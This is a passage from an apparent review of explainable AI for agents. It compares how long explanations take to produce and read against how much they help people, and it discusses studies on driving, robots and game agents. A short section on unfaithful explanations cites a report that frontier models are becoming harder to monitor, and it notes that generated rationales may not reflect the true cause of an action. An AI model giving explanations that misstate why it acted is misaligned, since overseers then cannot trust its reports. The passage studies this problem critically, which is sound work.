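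Neither paper by Lera-Leri and colleagues tested explanations on people. The 2026 paper applies a readability formula to the language model's wording. By this formula, the degree-planning explanations require about 21 years of formal education, which makes them far too difficult for students choosing undergraduate courses. Lera-Leri and colleagues plan a study in which students will rate how satisfying, useful and complete the explanations are. As with the nurse schedules, asking for a prediction, such as whether Programming Fundamentals could move to semester 3, would test understanding more directly.

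## Explanations in words while the agent is acting

A passenger wants to know within seconds why a car is braking, while a student with a question about a degree plan can wait for the answer. Explaining in words is slow for the passenger's purpose because, after finding the reason for an action, the system still has to put it into words, and the user has to hear or read them.

### Where the delay comes from

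For someone watching an agent, the wait for an explanation has four parts:

total delay = deciding + building the explanation + generating the text + delivering it.

The agent takes time to choose its action. A program then finds the reasons for that choice, for example by computing a saliency map or working its way up a goal-plan tree. A language model turns the reasons into text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a voice or screen delivers the text. If the user asks about a past action, the agent has already chosen it, so the user waits only for the last three steps.

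A language model that generates 50 tokens a second takes four seconds to write a 200-token explanation, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres. Saying the explanation aloud takes much longer, about a minute at a comfortable pace, because 200 tokens are roughly 150 English words.

Because the model writes about 15 times faster than a voice speaks, the car can start talking as soon as the first sentence is ready. After processing its input, the model writes a 15-token sentence in 0.3 seconds, while the car travels about 4 metres. The voice then takes another four or five seconds to say it. Once the voice has started, the number of words therefore matters more than the model's speed.

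Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, timed prediction and explanation separately for a program that predicts the download speed of a 5G device on a mobile robot. Each prediction took about 5 milliseconds. Reading the network's attention weights, which indicate the past moments it drew on, added 0.6 milliseconds. Combining the weights with a gradient-based attribution added 2.8 milliseconds. SHAP with 16 samples, which they timed outside the live system, would have added about 15 milliseconds. The combination was the most faithful of the three, though not the fastest. The published figures conflict on whether attention or SHAP was the least faithful.

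These explanations were numbers rather than text. Putting one into words would take longer than computing it, since at 50 tokens a second even a single token takes 20 milliseconds, longer than any of them took to compute. For other methods, computing the explanation is the slower step. One-pixel occlusion took almost 11 seconds to produce a saliency map, before any time spent describing it in words.

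### Before, during or after the action

An explanation that comes before an action gives the user a chance to object. This works only if producing the explanation takes less time than the gap between decision and action. A car that plans a lane change ten seconds ahead can announce it, but a car that has to brake for a child has no time to explain first. If the action has to wait for the text, the time spent generating the text adds to the agent's reaction time.

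Some agents have plenty of time to generate explanations. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a control system built for a robotic lander that would collect samples on an icy moon such as Europa. On a test rig at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a language model ranked possible digging sites and justified its ranking. Choosing a site took about 8 minutes and 40 seconds, from the first photograph to a final check with a probe, so a few more seconds spent generating text would hardly matter.

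On a real mission, delivery would take longest. Europa is more than four times as far from Earth as the Sun is, so a message would take over half an hour to arrive. A lander without a relay satellite could contact Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. Asking operators to approve every choice would use up much of the lander's short life, so Touma and colleagues designed it to act without waiting for them.

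An explanation given during an action can help passengers understand what they see and feel, but it may be out of date by the time it ends. For example, a car may pass a cyclist before it finishes saying that it is slowing down for them. The program therefore has to record the situation at the moment of the decision and describe that, not what the cameras show when the text is ready.

Explanations given afterwards can be more detailed because there is more time. *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, 2022) discusses a hypothetical case in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it. Investigators would need a comprehensive and faithful account of what the car observed and which road rules it acted on, whereas passengers need something simpler. A detailed account is possible only if the car saved this information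 at the time, since a language model asked to explain the crash the next day has nothing else to work from.

### Rewording a structured record

One way to keep generated text accurate is to let an ordinary program find the facts and use a language model only for the wording. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tried this with a robot arm that helps a person inspect trays of 12 computer drive cases. When the robot was unsure whether a case was damaged, it left the case for the person to check.

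The researchers recorded 18 runs. For each run, a program stored three values in an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them: the duration, the number of inspections and the number of times the robot was unsure. The program labelled each value as typical or atypical, compared every pair of runs and joined the facts together. A language model small enough to run on one graphics card then reworded each of the 153 comparisons, with instructions to make it shorter and simpler and keep its meaning.

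The table gives average lengths for three levels of detail, with listening times at 150 words a minute.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Listening time before | Listening time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 11 s | 7 s |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 4 min 57 s | 42 s |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 11 min 55 s | 53 s |

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues did not formally time the system, but they estimate that it took 10 to 20 seconds to produce an explanation. They consider this acceptable after the event but too slow for a live conversation. Rewording the explanation saves the listener 11 minutes at the highest level of detail, but less than four seconds at the lowest, where the rewording may take longer than the time it saves.

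Rewording didn't always work. The model turned one 4,876-word comparison into 941 words of bullet points, which would take over six minutes to hear and scored even worse on a readability formula than the original. When the researchers asked for shorter versions, the model cut explanations at the medium and high levels to just over 60 words on average, but a user who asks for this has to wait for the model again.

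To check that rewording had preserved the meaning, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared before and after. The similarity averaged 0.71 to 0.87, where 1 means the words appear in identical proportions. This measure ignores word order, so "Plan X is shorter than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is shorter than Plan X" would score 1 despite contradicting each other. Checking each number and comparison against the stored record would be a better test. The researchers did not test whether people understood the robot better.

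### Reasoning first or acting first

When one language model both controls an agent and explains its actions, the order of the model's output determines how long the agent waits before acting. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared models that write their reasoning before choosing an action, models that choose first and then explain, and models that write no reasoning.

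The models received camera images and written instructions. In one driving task, they gave directions in underground car parks, for example to find the exit. In another, they predicted a path towards a target, such as a parked car. The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm on 90 household-style tasks, with ten attempts at each. The navigation score is the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

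| Order | Navigation score | Average path error | Robot-arm attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 73.5% | 1.82 m | 62.0% |
| Reason, then act | 72.1% | 1.83 m | 67.1% |
| Act, then explain | 74.5% | 1.80 m | 69.2% |

Acting first did best on all three tasks, but the margins were small. On the robot-arm tasks, it succeeded about 19 more times in 900 attempts than reasoning first did. Lin and colleagues also trained a separate model for each row, so training might account for the differences. They partly addressed this with a driving model trained on an equal mix of both orders. That model scored 74.0% on navigation when it acted first and 71.7% when it reasoned first, which is good evidence that the order itself matters.

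Reasoning first sometimes helps, as it raised the navigation score of a less capable driving model from 63.7% to 68.9%. The strongest driving model scored 73.9% on navigation when its reasoning was shorter and kept to relevant details, and its path error fell to 1.74 metres, the lowest of all. Lin and colleagues argue that such reasoning is expensive to produce for training. They report no results for acting first with this shorter reasoning, so it is unknown which order is better for a model trained on it. The driving data are private, which makes the driving results hard to reproduce.

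The difference in delay is much larger, although Lin and colleagues calculated it from token counts rather than timing it. A navigation decision took 3 tokens and the reasoning averaged 130, so a model that acts first can deliver its decision after 3 tokens instead of 133, about 44 times faster. For the robot arm, with 7 action tokens and 172 reasoning tokens, acting first is about 26 times faster.

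If the model generated 50 tokens a second, the driving decision would take 0.06 seconds if it came first in the output and 2.66 seconds if it came last. A car moving through a car park at 10 km/h covers about 7 metres in 2.66 seconds. The robot arm chooses a new action at every step, so the delay adds up. An attempt of the maximum 400 steps would take 24 minutes with reasoning before each action and under a minute with actions alone.

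These ratios leave out the time both versions spend processing the image and instructions before writing anything. If that took 0.2 seconds, the 44-fold advantage would shrink to 11-fold. Acting first also doesn't shorten a passenger's wait for the complete explanation, because the full output has 133 tokens in both cases.

### When the text doesn't report the cause

Fluent text written after a decision may not describe what caused it. Fast text explanations of agents began with *rationale generation*, which did not claim to describe the cause. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) defines a rationale as an explanation of an agent's behaviour as if a human had behaved that way. The paper states that the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision in order to respond in real time.

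Sixty people played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river full of floating logs, and explained each move aloud while the game paused. A neural network trained on more than 2,000 of these explanations learned to turn a game position and a move into a sentence explaining the move. One version took only the 7-by-7 squares around the frog as input, while the other took the whole board and produced longer explanations that seemed to reflect more planning ahead.

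In one study, 128 people rated both kinds of rationale above randomly chosen human explanations and below the best human ones. The randomly chosen explanations often described the wrong situation. In another study, 65 people compared the two kinds directly. They preferred the whole-board version for confidence in the agent (48 to 15), for explaining a mistake (46 to 17) and for explaining an unexpected action (45 to 18).

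These preferences are evidence only that the rationales were plausible. Ehsan and colleagues had found that an agent could play well with a limited view, so a whole-board rationale could cite a log that such an agent never saw. Human players also made the moves in both studies, so there was no agent's decision for the rationales to describe.

Reasoning that comes before an action can at least influence it. Lin and colleagues tested this on a model that reasons before it acts. When they replaced its reasoning with a fixed text that always recommended a right turn, its navigation score fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. The score fell to 16.8% when they kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only words such as "left" and "right".

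Lin and colleagues conclude that the model follows its reasoning and doesn't merely match words. But the reasoning ended by stating the decision, and reversing the directions reversed that statement too, so the model may simply have copied the last line. The experiment shows that the stated conclusion controlled the action, but not that the stated reasons, such as an exit sign, led to the conclusion. On the path task, the fixed text raised the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, so reasoning that precedes an action can still have little effect on it.

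If the model acts first, its explanation can't have influenced the action. The explanation may still be accurate, because the network that writes it also chose the action, using the same image. However, the network also receives the chosen action as input and has learned to write a reason that fits it. A developer could substitute a different action and check whether the model produces an equally fluent reason for it. Lin and colleagues measured the agents' task performance but not whether the explanations were true.

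The lander raises a similar problem. Touma and colleagues say that the language model's justifications make its decisions fully traceable. But when an operator asks for more detail, the system sends the model a new request, and the reply is newly generated text, not a record of how the model ranked the sites. The probe can confirm that the ground is soft enough to dig, but not that the model chose the site for that reason.

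The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. There may then be no earlier text to compare an explanation with, but developers can still test the stated cause. If the explanation is that a car braked for a cyclist, they can remove the cyclist from the recorded scene and rerun the agent. This takes at least one extra run for each claim, so it suits an investigation better than a live ride.

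Users can't easily notice the problem. Reading GPT-4's explanations of its own answers raised people's confidence in predicting its other answers much more than it raised their accuracy.

### Timing and content in automated driving

Even an instant explanation can come at a bad moment. In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 people rode in a simulated self-driving car wearing a virtual-reality headset. At different times, they watched the road, did a phone-based counting task with regular breaks, or watched a video without breaks.

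In one version, the car's voice commented on every event as it happened. In the other, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on what the researchers had chosen in advance for each combination of passenger activity and event importance. When the voice commented on an event in both versions, it used the same recording, so differences in wording could not affect the result.

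Passengers rated the selective version as more appropriate and much less of an interruption, but their trust did not differ between the two versions. The difference in interruption is unsurprising, since a system that speaks less often has fewer chances to interrupt. To separate the effect of timing from that of the number of messages, the study would have needed a third version that spoke as often as the selective one but at arbitrary moments. The study also relied on ratings, so it can't show whether passengers understood the car less well when it said nothing.

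The results suggest that delay is sometimes acceptable. A message about a blocked drop-off point is still useful 20 seconds later, so even a system as slow as the one for the inspection robot could prepare it in time. That system would be too slow for events that the passenger needs to know about immediately.

The display that Kenny and colleagues tested may have made ordinary driving harder to understand, which is also evidence for staying silent during routine driving. Hamid and colleagues suggest that passengers have less need for explanations of what they can already see. A passenger watching a pedestrian cross hardly needs to hear why the car has stopped, but one looking at a phone may have missed the pedestrian.

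The content of an explanation matters as well as its timing. Hamid and colleagues cite earlier research in which explaining why a vehicle acted improved understanding and trust more than only describing the action. Omeiza's simulator study with 39 passengers varied how specific the explanations were and how accurately the car perceived its surroundings. Varying both together makes sense because a vague explanation can hide a perception error. For example, a car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian reveals the error if it says "stopping for a pedestrian", but not if it says "stopping for an obstacle", which is still true.

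Surveys of what people want are weaker evidence because respondents are predicting their own reactions. *What's Happening* (2025), a survey of 30 people, reports that 21 felt uneasy when they could not understand an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, and 27 believed that explanations would increase their trust. The virtual-reality study can't confirm or refute these predictions because the car gave explanations in both versions.

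### Ways to cut the delay

*Templates* are the fastest way to produce a sentence. The program fills the gaps in a prepared text such as "Slowing down because of [object] ahead", which takes almost no time and can't add invented details. But the designer has to foresee every kind of reason, and a sentence that fits the template may leave out what made the situation unusual. Templates also don't determine how much detail to include. Fixed rules for joining facts produced the inspection robot's original comparisons, and the most detailed ones averaged almost 1,800 words.

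A system can give a short answer first and add detail if the user wants it. "Braking, pedestrian ahead" takes about a tenth of a second to generate at 50 tokens a second. But the user may act on it before hearing an important qualification, and the system can't take it back if a slower check finds a different cause. For the lander's operators, Touma and colleagues similarly condense the language model's prose into a few fields, including a reason, a rank and a confidence score. These are quick to read, but a score such as 8 out of 10 can look more precise than the judgement behind it.

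*Smaller models* generate text faster on the same hardware. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest using a smaller model or a *quantised* version of their existing one, which stores its numbers with less precision. They did not measure how much time this would save or how it would affect accuracy. A smaller model may follow instructions less reliably, and their existing model already produced the 941-word explanation. Shortening a long spoken answer would also save more time than using a faster model, because speaking the answer takes longer than generating it.

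*Caching*, another form of amortisation, means storing explanations and reusing them in similar situations. A program can also write explanations for the agent's most likely next actions in advance, though nobody will hear some of them. A reused explanation may miss a detail that is different in the new situation, and a change to the agent's policy can make every stored explanation wrong.

Average delays can make caching look better than it is. If the system answers 80% of questions from its cache in 0.05 seconds and takes four seconds for the rest, the average delay is only 0.84 seconds, but users still wait four seconds for one answer in five. Those slow answers are likely to be about situations the system has rarely encountered, which is when users most need an explanation.

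## Judging methods on both criteria together

To choose between explanation methods, a developer needs to know how much computation each one needs and how much it helps people, preferably measured on the same agent. Few studies measure both, and those that do usually measure one more thoroughly than the other.

### A causal model of a StarCraft II agent

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure both comprehensibility and computational cost in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. Their agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The method starts with a hand-drawn graph of which quantities affect which. For example, supply depots and barracks make it possible to train soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy units and buildings. Each arrow corresponds to an action. While the agent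 trains, a program fits equations that estimate how strongly each quantity affects the next.

To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports only the first and last links. If a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the program answers that building supply depots was more desirable, because the agent needs more depots and its goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. It gets this answer by comparing the agent's one depot with the three that the equations give as the best number.

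Madumal and colleagues first tested the method without people, by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. They tried three kinds of equation on six agents. The table shows how often the predictions were right and, in brackets, how long the equations took to fit.

| Task | Linear equations | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 83.8% (0.007 s) | 81.6% (0.018 s) | 86.0% (0.03 s) |
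| Driving up a hill | 69.7% (0.020 s) | 57.8% (0.037 s) | 69.6% (0.32 s) |
| Taxi | 68.2% (0.001 s) | 74.2% (0.001 s) | 67.9% (0.49 s) |
| Lunar lander | 68.4% (0.002 s) | 63.7% (0.002 s) | 72.1% (0.33 s) |
| Two-legged walker | 56.9% (0.010 s) | 56.4% (0.015 s) | 56.7% (0.41 s) |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% (0.144 s) | 91.8% (0.025 s) | 91.4% (3.33 s) |

Neural networks took between 4 and 490 times as long as linear equations, but were more accurate on only two tasks, by 2.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The slowest took 3.33 seconds, which is negligible for a computation done once. Drawing the graph, which is also done once, probably takes a person longer, but nobody measured that time.

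In the human test, 120 people in four equal groups watched clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group saw no explanations, another saw simple statements saying which quantity an action was likely to increase, and two saw causal explanations at different levels of detail. Participants then made eight predictions, scoring two points for a right answer and one for "I don't know", so someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16.

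The group given the shorter causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, compared with 8.97 for those given simple statements (p = 0.034) and 8.53 for those given no explanation (p = 0.006). Counting only right answers, the groups scored about 68%, 56% and 53%. A group given more detailed causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly different from the score with the shorter ones. People rated the shorter causal explanations higher than the simple statements for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail, but not significantly higher for ease of understanding. Trust did not differ significantly either, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

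The study's computational and human tests can't be fully combined. The program generated every explanation in advance, so participants never waited for one, and the paper gives no time per explanation. The human test also used the agent that the equations predicted best, so it can't show whether people would benefit from explanations of the walker, whose next action the equations predicted only 57% of the time. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also identifies a problem with fidelity. The equations describe the environment rather than the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it.

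### Explaining a team of agents

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) studies teams in which each agent acts on its own and sees only its surroundings, such as robots that rescue victims and fight fires. The agents share no clock, so a program can't always determine which of two tasks came first. It draws a diagram with a node for each task, labelled with the robots that did it, and adds arrows only where the order is certain.

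The program also answers questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" It compares points in 100 runs where those robots did the task with points where they did not, and finds a minimal set of conditions that separates the two. It describes a condition as something that "must" happen if it certainly came before the task, and as something that "may" need to happen if the order is unknown.

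In the worst case, finding these conditions takes time proportional to 3ᶠ ÷ ln F, where F is the number of relevant features, so each extra feature nearly triples the time. In practice, every explanation took less than a second on a 2.1 GHz processor, for teams of up to nine agents and problems of up to 19 tasks. The rival method, which explained each agent separately and joined the results, also took less than a second. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer either method, and we can't tell from "under one second" how quickly the time grows with team size.

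The explanations differed much more in length. These are the numbers of conditions in answers to "when" questions:

| Environment | New method: "must" | New method: "may" | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Collecting food | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Opening doors | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The warehouse answer took less than a second to compute, but it has 153 conditions, none of which is certain. At three seconds per condition, it would take nearly eight minutes to read.

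Each diagram is even more compact, with 8 nodes for search and rescue against 534 in the rival method's graphs, but it covers only one run, while the graphs cover all 100. Those runs produced 100 different diagrams, which together have about 800 nodes.

Boggess and colleagues converted the diagrams into tables and lists of rules, then tested these on 20 people. Participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the rival method's. They rated the new summaries significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness. In a second test, 21 people answered questions using the written explanations. They scored 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations higher with the new method on all three types of question, and rated it higher on all seven scales. Response times were similar for both methods in the first test, and the "may" conditions did not slow people down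 in the second.

Differences of two or three standard deviations are suspiciously large. In one question, participants had to select every task that could happen after robot 2 checked the stairs. The new explanation listed the tasks that "will" and "may" come next, so participants could copy the answer from it, while the rival explanation left out the "may" tasks. Neither test included a group without explanations. The second used only four robots and four tasks, so nobody had to read anything like the warehouse answer.

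### The reader's time as a cost

Reading an explanation takes time, but it can save time by helping someone find an answer sooner. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which people given larger explanations responded more slowly and were less satisfied.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* gives the clearest comparison of time and accuracy for an agent. Its 70 participants had to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee after the researchers tampered with its surroundings. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the run. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to choose the right action. Participants then picked one of four objects and one of four things that might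 have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without | Minutes with pictures | Minutes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the robot didn't need | 27% | 3% | 4.37 | 3.80 |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% | 3.27 | 3.75 |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% | 3.65 | 4.02 |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% | 2.91 | 3.16 |
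| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The overall difference in time was not significant (p = 0.35). If the answers were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 minutes faster with the pictures to 0.5 minutes slower, so the pictures may have added some reading time. That would matter little given the gain in accuracy. Time divided by accuracy was about 5.5 minutes per correct diagnosis with the pictures and 13.9 without. People with the pictures also reported a lower mental workload.

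The experiment leaves out some of the time a real investigation would take. The researchers included a snapshot of the moment the robot first went wrong, which a user would normally have to find. The pictures came from an additional network with 25 million parameters, as large as the agent's own model of its world, but the paper doesn't report how long the network took to train or generate a picture.

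The evidence on time is less encouraging when people work alongside an agent. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and virtual agents. They concluded that explanations made teams faster in about half of the studies that measured speed and made no difference in the other half. But few studies measured speed. Three found an improvement, four found no significant difference and two reported no statistical test. None found that explanations significantly slowed teams down.

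Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that the time spent displaying and reading explanations may cancel out the time saved by making fewer mistakes. This is plausible, but a non-significant result can also mean that a study was too small. Testing the idea would require separate timings for reading, acting and correcting mistakes.

For agents built on language models, the reader often starts with a long log. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface for exploring such logs and compares it with an existing dashboard. Eight people answered all five types of question faster with the new interface. The difference was 59 seconds for questions about how the agent had spent its time (p = 0.008) and 74 seconds for questions about what it had produced (p = 0.023). Only the first of these differences would remain significant after a strict correction for five tests. Still, saving a minute per question would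 matter more to most users than a few seconds of computing.

### Discarding methods that lose on both criteria

One rule is to discard any method that another beats on one criterion and at least equals on the other. Economists call such a method *dominated*. The rule requires no judgement about how many seconds of computation a gain in understanding is worth.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) provide data for judging methods on both criteria in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*. They used four methods to explain an agent that moves bicycles between five docking stations. Each method produces a counterfactual state, in which the agent would have acted differently. One method trains a network to generate such states, and the other three search for states that the system could reach.

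| Method | Preparation | Average time per explanation | Features changed (of 38) | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 14–16 hours | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| Evolutionary search, future | None | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| Evolutionary search, past | None | 71 s | 59% | 100% |
| Tree search | None | 191 s | 31% | 100% |

In an impossible state, a station might hold more bicycles than it has docks. If fewer changes and more possible states make an explanation better, the search through the future dominates the search through the past, because it is faster and at least as good in every column. Ruling out the search through the past leaves the other three methods.

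But the search through the past answers a different question, which is what would have had to happen earlier for the agent to act differently now, and discarding it would leave a user with no answer. Its explanations were also more varied. The columns are only proxies for comprehensibility, since Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. The difference between 57% and 59% may also be too small to matter.

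The rule's main weakness is that it often leaves several methods to choose from. Including "no explanation" as a candidate makes the rule more useful, because giving no explanation requires no computation and therefore dominates any method that doesn't improve people's performance on the task.

### Setting a time limit

A second rule is to set the longest acceptable delay and choose the most comprehensible method that stays within it. The table describes three invented methods, with invented results from a four-option prediction test.

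| Invented method | Typical delay | 95% arrive within | Reading time | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.01 s | 0.05 s | 3 s | 40% |
| Trained network | 1 s | 2 s | 6 s | 55% |
| Search | 4 s | 60 s | 25 s | 70% |

None of the three is dominated, because each slower method helps people more. Suppose at least 95% of explanations have to arrive within the limit. The ranking then depends on the situation:

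- With a limit of 0.1 seconds, as for a warning in a moving car, only the template qualifies.
- With a limit of 5 seconds, as in a conversation with a household robot, the network comes first and the template second.
- For offline review of one accident, the search comes first, the network second and the template last.

A developer who looked only at typical delays would choose the search for the household robot, and one user in 20 would then wait more than a minute. The offline ranking can also change if there are many decisions to review. Reading explanations of 1,000 decisions would take nearly seven hours with the search and an hour and 40 minutes with the network.

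A time limit can make a small difference in delay decisive. With a limit of 5 seconds, a method that takes 5.1 seconds is rejected, however much it helps people, while one that takes 4.9 seconds is not penalized for being slower than the rest. The limit should therefore be based on the user's situation, unlike the three-second cap in the comparison of saliency maps. A limit on delay also doesn't account for one-off computation, and the best method that meets it may still be no better than giving no explanation.

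### Combining both criteria in one score

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, propose a single score for a whole system. Each goal n, such as accuracy, fidelity or the user's performance, receives a grade gₙ from 0 to 1 and a weight wₙ for its importance. The weights add up to 1, and the score is

utility = (w₁ × g₁) × (w₂ × g₂) × (w₃ × g₃) × …

They argue for a combined measure because goals can conflict. In online share trading, for example, a detailed explanation may give the user more confidence but take so long to read that the price changes in the meantime. Computational cost is not among the goals they list, but a developer could add reducing delay as another.

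Multiplying the grades makes the whole score zero if any goal gets a zero. This suits a strict requirement, such as a legal duty to be fair. It is less suitable for delay, because a slow explanation may still be better than none.

A more serious problem is that the formula's weights do not affect the ranking. They are the same for every method, so they multiply every score by the same number. Suppose the three invented methods get comprehensibility grades (their prediction scores corrected for chance) of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and speed grades of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The products are 0.20, 0.32 and 0.18, so the network ranks first whether comprehensibility has a weight of 10% or 90%.

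One repair is to use the weights as exponents, so that each grade is raised to the power of its weight before the multiplication. The weights then matter a great deal:

| Weight on comprehensibility | Template | Trained network | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Each method ranks first in one row. Rosenfeld and Richardson acknowledge that the weights and grades can be subjective, and that there is no accepted scale for grading qualities such as fidelity. A single score is useful within one organisation that has agreed on its priorities, but in a published comparison it hides information that readers with other priorities need.

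### What extra computing buys

All three rules would matter less if one method were both the fastest and the easiest to understand. Whether the two criteria conflict depends on what the extra computation achieves.

Extra computation sometimes makes explanations more faithful to the agent's behavior. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) compares a tree search with a trained generator in a small game where an agent has to shoot a dragon. Each method had to produce a state in which the agent would take a requested action instead of its original one. When tested, the agent took the requested action in all of the states the search produced, but in only 58% of the generator's. However, the search found no state for about a quarter of the requests, mostly because a well-trained agent would never take the requested action.

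In a test with 121 people, those who saw the search's explanations, which had better fidelity, predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the generator's (p = 0.0185, one-sided test). They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given purpose (53% correct against 59%, with 50% expected from guessing). The researchers showed people only realistic states, which removed one of the generator's main faults and may have narrowed the gap.

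Extra computation can also produce a shorter explanation. For the bicycle agent, the tree search took more than five times as long as the faster evolutionary search, but changed about 12 features instead of 22. The shorter list may help a user who has to read it, but probably not if they have to wait three minutes for it.

Other ways of shortening an explanation take almost no computing. One is to drop the reasons that apply equally to the foil. Another, used in *Distal Explanations*, is to imitate each agent with a decision tree that has no more end points than the agent has actions. On five of the six tasks that Madumal and colleagues had used, the small tree's accuracy in predicting the agent's actions was within four percentage points of an unrestricted tree's. On StarCraft II, the small tree was 11 points more accurate. A simpler explanation therefore need not be less faithful or slower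 to produce.

In other cases, a slower method brings no improvement for users to notice. The neural networks for the StarCraft II agent took 23 times as long to fit as linear equations and predicted the agent's actions less accurately.

The same extra computing can be worthwhile for one task but not another. *Distal Explanations* trains an additional network to predict which later action the current one makes possible. This makes it possible to explain, for example, that the agent is training soldiers so that it can attack. The researchers tested these explanations on 90 people in three scenarios, with 30 for each combination of scenario and explanation.

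| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | With the later action added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Adding the later action improved accuracy significantly over causal explanations only in the third scenario, where participants had to choose their own next action to help the agent, so knowing what the agent would need was useful. The gains of 7 and 9 points in the other scenarios may also be real. With 120 answers per group, a 7-point difference is only about one standard error, and a study would need roughly seven times as many answers to detect it reliably.

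### What a joint report should state

A report on both criteria should name the hardware and give setup time separately from the time per explanation. Readers can then work out how many explanations they would need before a method with a longer setup saves time overall. For the bicycle agent, the generator would take less total time, including training, than the faster evolutionary search after roughly 1,400 to 1,700 explanations. Setup time should include people's work, such as drawing a causal graph, and any runs of the agent that the method needs. The report should also give times in seconds, because a ratio such as time overhead doesn't show how long anyone waits. It should include the slowest times alongside averages, because a short average can hide some long waits, as it does with cached explanations.

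For the human test, the report should describe the task, what the control group saw, how many people took part and how many answers each gave. It should also give the time people took, along with a margin of error, since a non-significant difference doesn't prove that reading was free. The four main studies in this comparison each leave out something important:

| | StarCraft II | Robot teams | Coffee robot | Bicycle sharing |
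|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for explanations | Not stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| One-off cost | Fitting the equations only | Time to produce the 100 runs not stated | Network size only | Stated |
| Time per explanation | Not stated | Under 1 s | Not stated | Averages only |
| Human task | Predict the next action | Answer questions about the team | Find the fault | None |
| Control group | No explanation | Rival method only | Same snapshots, no generated pictures | None |
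| People | 120 | 20 and 21 | 70 | 0 |

The studies with participants also used explanations prepared in advance. A method that takes 35 seconds per explanation may help people less when they have to wait for each one, because they may forget what they wanted to know or stop asking. To measure this, researchers would have to deliver each explanation with the method's actual delay.
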